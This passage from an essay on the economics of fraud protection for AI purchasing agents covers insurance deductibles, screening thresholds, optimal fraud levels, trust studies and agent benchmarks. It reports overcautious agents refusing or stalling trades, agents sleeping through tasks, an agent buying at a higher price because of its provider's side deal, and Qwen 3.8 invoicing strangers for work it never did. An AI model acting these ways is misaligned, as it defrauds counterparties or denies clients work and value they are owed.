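The usual remedy is to leave part of each loss with the client. If the client bears the first *d* dollars, the $20 checks save it 0.08*d* on average, so running them is worthwhile when *d* is more than $250. Just above that level, the premium could be about $75. Including the checks and an average of $5 in uninsured losses, the client would spend about $100 in total, compared with $400 for full cover without the checks.

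An AI agent does not bear this cost, so the deduction works only through the client, which chooses the model and sets its limits. An insured client might choose a cheaper model that more sellers can fool. An underwriter can discourage this by covering only models that have passed independent tests, or by requiring spending limits enforced outside the agent.

A client can also stage a loss, for example by sending $4,000 to a seller it secretly owns, reporting a fraud and collecting the payout. Collateral makes this less profitable because the seller forfeits its deposit, but the underwriter also needs to investigate who received the money.

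The UK's reimbursement scheme has tested moral hazard, the risk that customers who expect refunds will take less care. The regulator let banks deduct £100 from refunds because of this risk. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, an evaluation for the regulator, found that scam losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after reimbursement became mandatory. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) says the policy gave payment firms a stronger incentive to invest in preventing fraud. That incentive may have outweighed any loss of caution among customers. The regulator had also started publishing data on firms' fraud performance, which may have contributed to the fall.

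There is less direct evidence about how careful customers are. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) found that banks returned 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, or £316 million, in the scheme's first 18 months. They rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and the regulator saw no sign that people had become significantly less cautious. But the bank has to prove gross negligence, so ordinary carelessness would hardly show up in these rejections. The £100 deduction also gives someone about to send £50,000 little reason to be careful.

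### Losses that no payout repairs

A policy pays only for the kinds of loss it defines, so one limited to the $4,000 purchase wouldn't cover files that a thief destroys with a stolen login. Some harms also have no agreed price. Hua and colleagues give the examples of defamation, biased results, loss of privacy and psychological harm. An underwriter can compensate a client for leaked plans, but competitors who saw them will still have the information.

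A client also cannot claim for a loss it never discovers. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a client wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 but buys it for $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with the more expensive seller. The item arrives and the price is within budget, so the client has no reason to suspect that it lost $25.

A refund can also arrive too late. UK banks have up to 35 business days, about seven weeks, to decide a complicated scam claim, and a business that needed the lost £4,000 for Friday's wages may have closed by then.

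## The cost of too much caution

An agent that refuses to deal with any stranger will record no losses, but it gives up the profit it would have made from honest sellers, and its accounts won't show that missed profit.

Suppose 100 sellers, 90 of them honest, each offer the purchasing agent one batch of data for $400. A good batch is worth $500 to the agent, so the agent gains $100 from each honest seller and loses $400 to each cheat. An agent that could recognize every cheat would make $9,000. The table compares four policies for an agent that can't.

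| Policy | Lost to cheats | Profit forgone on honest sellers | Fees | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade with nobody | $0 | $9,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Trust everyone | $4,000 | $0 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Free screen that rejects 80% of cheats and 20% of honest sellers | $800 | $1,800 | $0 | $6,400 |
| Escrow at $12 a deal, with full refunds | $0 | $0 | $1,200 | $7,800 |

A client who looks only at fraud would rate trading with nobody as highly as using escrow, because neither loses anything to cheats. The screen is worth having because it saves $3,200 and gives up only $1,800, but the $1,800 won't appear in any record.

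Escrow earns $9,000 minus 100 times the fee. At $26 a deal it earns no more than the free screen, and at $40 it earns no more than trusting everyone. Using the $12 escrow and the screen together earns $6,312, less than either earns alone. Once escrow refunds the agent's losses, the screen saves only a few fees but still turns away 18 honest sellers.

The best policy depends on how many sellers are honest. If 99 of the 100 were honest, trusting everyone would earn $9,500 and escrow would earn $8,700. If only 50 were honest, trusting everyone would lose $15,000, the screen would break even, and escrow would earn $3,800.

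Refusing an honest seller costs more if that seller would have sold to the agent again. Suppose each honest seller would sell the agent ten batches, while a cheat sends junk at once and never gets a second order. Trusting everyone with a first batch then earns $86,000, and the screen earns $71,200. An agent that buys in small steps can therefore try sellers that it should reject for a single deal.

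### How far to tighten a safeguard

Most screens can be stricter or looser. Suppose the agent scores each seller on suspicious signs and chooses the score at which it refuses to buy. The strict setting below is the screen from the first table.

| Setting | Cheats refused (of 10) | Honest sellers refused (of 90) | Loss saved by this step | Profit lost by this step | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
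| Off | 0 | 0 | – | – | $5,000 |
| Lenient | 5 | 3 | $2,000 | $300 | $6,700 |
| Moderate | 7 | 8 | $800 | $500 | $7,000 |
| Strict | 8 | 18 | $400 | $1,000 | $6,400 |
| Very strict | 9 | 40 | $400 | $2,200 | $4,600 |
| Refuse everyone | 10 | 90 | $400 | $5,000 | $0 |

The agent should stop at the moderate setting, because going from moderate to strict saves $400 but costs $1,000. The strict setting looks like a success only when compared with no screen at all, which earns $1,400 less.

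In general, let *s* be how strict a safeguard is, *F*(*s*) the expected loss to fraud, and *C*(*s*) the cost of the safeguard in fees and lost trade. The agent wants the lowest total of the two. It should keep tightening as long as *F* falls by more than *C* rises, and stop where

−*F*′(*s*) = *C*′(*s*)

At that point, the next dollar spent on protection saves exactly one dollar of loss.

The agent needs at least 80% of sellers to be honest to break even, so a stricter setting helps only if fewer than 80% of the additional sellers it refuses are honest. The moderate setting refuses seven sellers that the lenient one accepts. Five of them (71%) are honest, so the agent is right to refuse the group. The strict setting refuses 11 more, of whom ten (91%) are honest, so the agent should have bought from them.

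An agent will have trouble discovering this because it never learns whether the sellers it refused were honest. It can find out by placing small orders with some of them. A $40 order with each of those 11 sellers would lose $40 to the cheat and earn $100 in total from the other ten, for a net gain of $60. A patient cheat could still pass this test by filling the small order honestly and waiting for a larger one.

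### Why the best level of fraud is above zero

At the moderate setting, three cheats still get through and take $1,200. To stop all three, the agent would have to refuse the remaining 82 honest sellers and give up $8,200.

McKenzie argues in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* that businesses taking card payments should accept some fraud, because the measures that prevent it also turn away customers. McKenzie compares a fraud director who aims for zero fraud to a marketing director who aims to spend nothing on marketing. A business that insisted on shaking hands with every new customer would keep out most international fraud gangs but would also lose most of its customers. Even asking for a billing address loses some sales.

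He also observes that businesses with high profit margins tolerate more fraud, which the break-even formula explains. If a seller keeps a share *m* of the price as profit, it gains *m* from an honest customer and loses 1 − *m* to a thief, so the break-even chance of honesty is 1 − *m*. A video game company with a 90% margin can accept an order that is 10% likely to be honest. A shop with a 10% margin on game consoles needs to be 90% sure the order is honest.

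The number of cheats also depends on how easy it is to cheat. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, the central idea of Dan Davies's book *Lying for Money* is that fraud is an equilibrium phenomenon. If word spreads that an agent trusts everyone, more cheats will come. With 90 honest sellers, trusting everyone stops paying when the 23rd cheat arrives, so the agent should count the cheats its leniency would attract as well as those already in the market.

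The party that decides how much fraud to tolerate may not be the one that pays for it. McKenzie sees a role for regulation in cases such as identity theft, where firms can take risks at other people's expense. Similarly, a company that earned a commission on everything its AI agent bought would prefer looser fraud checks than the client would.

The argument for tolerating some fraud applies only to losses that the agent can cover with profits from other deals. Those profits can't reopen a business that one loss has closed. The client should therefore first rule out losses that could close the business or ruin the agent, and then weigh costs against savings for the rest.

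### Income and the right amount of trust

Economists have looked for the same trade-off in people's incomes. In *The Right Amount of Trust*, Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2009) compared household incomes at each level of trust, using the European Social Survey, which asks people how much they trust others on a scale from 0 to 10. They controlled for country, age, education, attitude to risk and other characteristics.

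Income rose with trust up to level 7 and then fell. Compared with people at level 7, those at level 1 earned 14% less, a gap about as large as the gain from a college degree, and those at level 10 earned 7.3% less. In a Swedish survey with 38,991 usable responses, income peaked at level 9 and was about 7.7% lower at level 10. Income peaked at a lower level of trust in countries where people trusted each other less, which makes sense if the best level depends on how honest other people are.

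Butler and colleagues conclude that trusting too little costs more than trusting too much. Each point of trust above or below the best level cost a little over 2% of income, so very suspicious people lost more mainly because they were further from that level. Someone at 1 was six points below it, while someone at 10 was only three points above. Most people were fairly close to it. The researchers estimate that half lost less than 1.6% of their potential income, and about a tenth lost more than 13%. The average person still trusted too little. In a country with an average trust of 5, the best level for income was 6.6.

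The proposed explanation is that trusting people make more deals but also get cheated more often. In the survey, trusting people reported fewer bad experiences with banks, repairers and sellers of food and used goods. This doesn't necessarily contradict the explanation, because being cheated makes people less trusting, and suspicious people may notice cheating more often.

To get around this problem, Butler and colleagues used people's freedom at work as a sign of how trustworthy they were, since trustworthy people tend to expect the same of others. They estimated that an increase in trust of about 2.5 points raised the frequency of being cheated by 62% of the average for used goods and 122% of the average for banks. These estimates assume that freedom at work has no other connection with being cheated, which is doubtful because skilled workers may have more freedom and also be better at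 avoiding or noticing cheats.

It is also uncertain whether trust changes income or income changes trust. Butler and colleagues point out that if prosperity simply made people more trusting, income would not fall at the top of the trust scale. They also estimated people's trust from the answers of second-generation immigrants whose families came from the same country. They reasoned that children inherit some of their parents' trust, but immigrants' answers don't depend on incomes back home. Income still rose and then fell as trust increased, peaking at 8.5. They found the same pattern in a laboratory game, where the players' earnings could not have caused their beliefs.

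Part of the fall in income at high levels of trust could arise because higher earnings make men less trusting. *Gender Differences in the Link between Income and Trust Levels* (Bilson, Jetter and Kristoffersen, 2017) followed 22,219 Australians between 2005 and 2014. Richer people were more trusting than poorer people, but when a man's income rose, his trust tended to fall. Women showed no such change. The study didn't test whether income peaks at some level of trust, and it couldn't rule out an effect of trust on income.

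### Trust and economic growth

Countries may also have a level of trust that is best for economic growth. *Trust and Growth* (Roth, 2024) studied 75 economies from 1980 to 2019. Growth rose with the share of people who said most others could be trusted, up to a share of 44.4%, and fell as the share rose further. The estimates imply that an economy with a share of 20% grows about 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than one at 44.4%. Most countries have a share well below 44.4%.

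Distrust can slow growth because people spend money on contracts and monitoring, and entrepreneurs who have to watch their partners have less time to develop new products. But very high trust may make people complacent, or help like-minded groups cooperate to get around the rules.

The evidence is mixed, as Roth acknowledges. Knack and Keefer's influential 1997 study found that economic growth was about 0.8 percentage points faster where the share of people who trust others was ten points higher. It covered only 29 economies, and for some of them it used trust surveys from the early 1990s to explain growth since 1980. Berggren and colleagues later examined 63 countries in the 1990s. Once they removed outliers, particularly China, the link was statistically significant in only 10% of their 1,140 calculations. Roth's earlier study put the best share for growth at 30%, so the exact turning point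 is very uncertain.

### How one buyer's caution costs others

Distrust could drive honest sellers out of the data market, as it drove owners of good cars out of the market in Akerlof's model. If 90% of sellers are honest, buyers will pay up to $450 for a batch, which is its average value. If only 60% are honest, buyers will pay at most $300, which is what a good batch costs to make. If the share falls below 60%, honest sellers can't cover their costs, and only cheats remain.

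Buyers who refuse honest sellers can push the market toward this point. Suppose an honest seller has fixed costs of $1,000 a month and 12 customers who each buy one batch a month. The seller earns $100 on each batch before fixed costs, so it clears $200 a month. If every customer adopts the strict screen, which turns away honest sellers 20% of the time, the seller averages 9.6 sales a month, loses $40 a month and eventually closes. A cheat that sends empty files has almost no costs and can stay in business. Each buyer that adopts the screen considers the deals it will lose, but not the harm to other buyers when a good supplier closes.

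A buyer whose accurate check exposes a cheat can also protect buyers who didn't check. The harm to others comes from caution by buyers who can't tell honest sellers from dishonest ones.

Charging everyone more to cover the risk can also drive away the best customers. In Akerlof's example of health insurance for older people, the healthiest drop out as the price rises, so the average customer becomes more expensive to insure. In a 1956 US survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. If an underwriter of AI agents raises its premiums after a run of frauds, it could likewise lose its most careful clients first.

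A good safeguard can increase trade. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares AI agents with the people in an earlier experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, where sellers knew better than buyers what the buyers needed. People bought 73% of the time when they couldn't verify which service they had received, and 88% when they could. AI agents without an assigned objective bought somewhat more often, at 77% and 98.5%.

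### AI agents that refuse or stall

Few tests measure how many good deals AI agents turn down. Ghosh's tests of wallet guards did this for software controls, but the evidence on agents' own judgment is less direct.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) describes AI agents trading in an auction where buyers and sellers could keep improving their offers until someone accepted. Agents running a model labeled GPT Large often changed their offers by one cent at a time until the round ended. They completed an average of 2.2 to 3.8 trades a round, when six would have been best, and achieved only 36% to 67% of the possible gains. Longer rounds might have produced more trades, but an agent that keeps haggling over a cent instead of accepting a good price will lose deals whenever the other side has a deadline.

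Other agents have held back from trading almost entirely. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses, with $1,000 per business and 77 hours to make a profit. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203 per business, largely because one lost $503.

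*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (新智元, 2026) says Astra calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable. Andon Labs thought this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data.

Astra was right about this contest, since a business that spent nothing would have beaten all 15 businesses. But 77 hours gave them little time to recover their advertising costs, so the result doesn't show that holding back would be best over a year. Astra probably didn't hold back for lack of ability, because an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, led Vending-Bench 2 in September 2026 with an average final balance of about $15,500. A client who chooses the agent with the smallest losses in a short trial may get one that hardly trades.

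Agents can be inactive for reasons other than caution. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. Nearly all chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. None earned anything, and together they spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on running the models. In the same test, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it hadn't done.

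An agent can be too trusting and too cautious at once. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), the AI shopkeeper that gave away goods in Anthropic's office also turned down good deals. If the agent had been more suspicious of everyone, it might have given away less, but it would also have refused more good deals.

### Whether AI agents should do things nobody can undo

One response to unreliable judgment is to bar AI agents from any irreversible act unless a person approves it. Anthropic came close to this in the second phase of Project Vend by giving its shopkeeper no means of paying suppliers, so a person had to check every purchase. The case for such a rule is strongest when nobody can estimate the possible loss, as with a login that opens all the client's files, because the agent then can't weigh the drawbacks of a precaution against the loss it would prevent.

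The objection is that the rule loses most of the benefit of having an agent. Splunk's *The Agent Economy: When AIs Pay Each Other* argues that an agent making dozens of paid requests for a single task can't ask a person about each one. Anthropic also wants guardrails that don't limit what its models can achieve economically. Hua and colleagues warn that clients who can't limit their losses will give agents only low-stakes work. Their standard accepts an underwriter's approval in place of the client's, so an irreversible step doesn't always have to wait for a person.

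Reviewing small payments can cost more than it saves. If a review costs $2, checking 1,000 irreversible payments of 26 cents would cost $2,000 to protect $260. A client could instead put $50 in a separate wallet and let the agent spend it freely. A ban on everything irreversible would also cover ordinary messages, since the agent can't take back what it has told a seller. But a $2 review is worth paying for before the agent shares a login, if the possible damage has no known limit. A better rule would require approval when the client can't state the maximum loss or can't afford it.

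A single final payment of $4,000 is a harder case because the loss is large but known. If one seller in ten is a cheat and the $2 review again catches 80% of the frauds the agent misses, the review is worth its cost when the agent misses more than one cheat in 160. GPT-6 Astra avoided all 127 traps in the Agent Money Benchmark, but that is too few traps to establish a miss rate below one in 160.

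Review is harder to justify if approval takes time. If waiting loses one good deal in 100, each worth $1,000 to the agent, the review effectively costs $12. It is then worthwhile only if the agent misses more than about one cheat in 27. Astra's record suggests that it misses a smaller share than that against simulated sellers, though a thief with $4,000 to gain would try harder than those sellers did.
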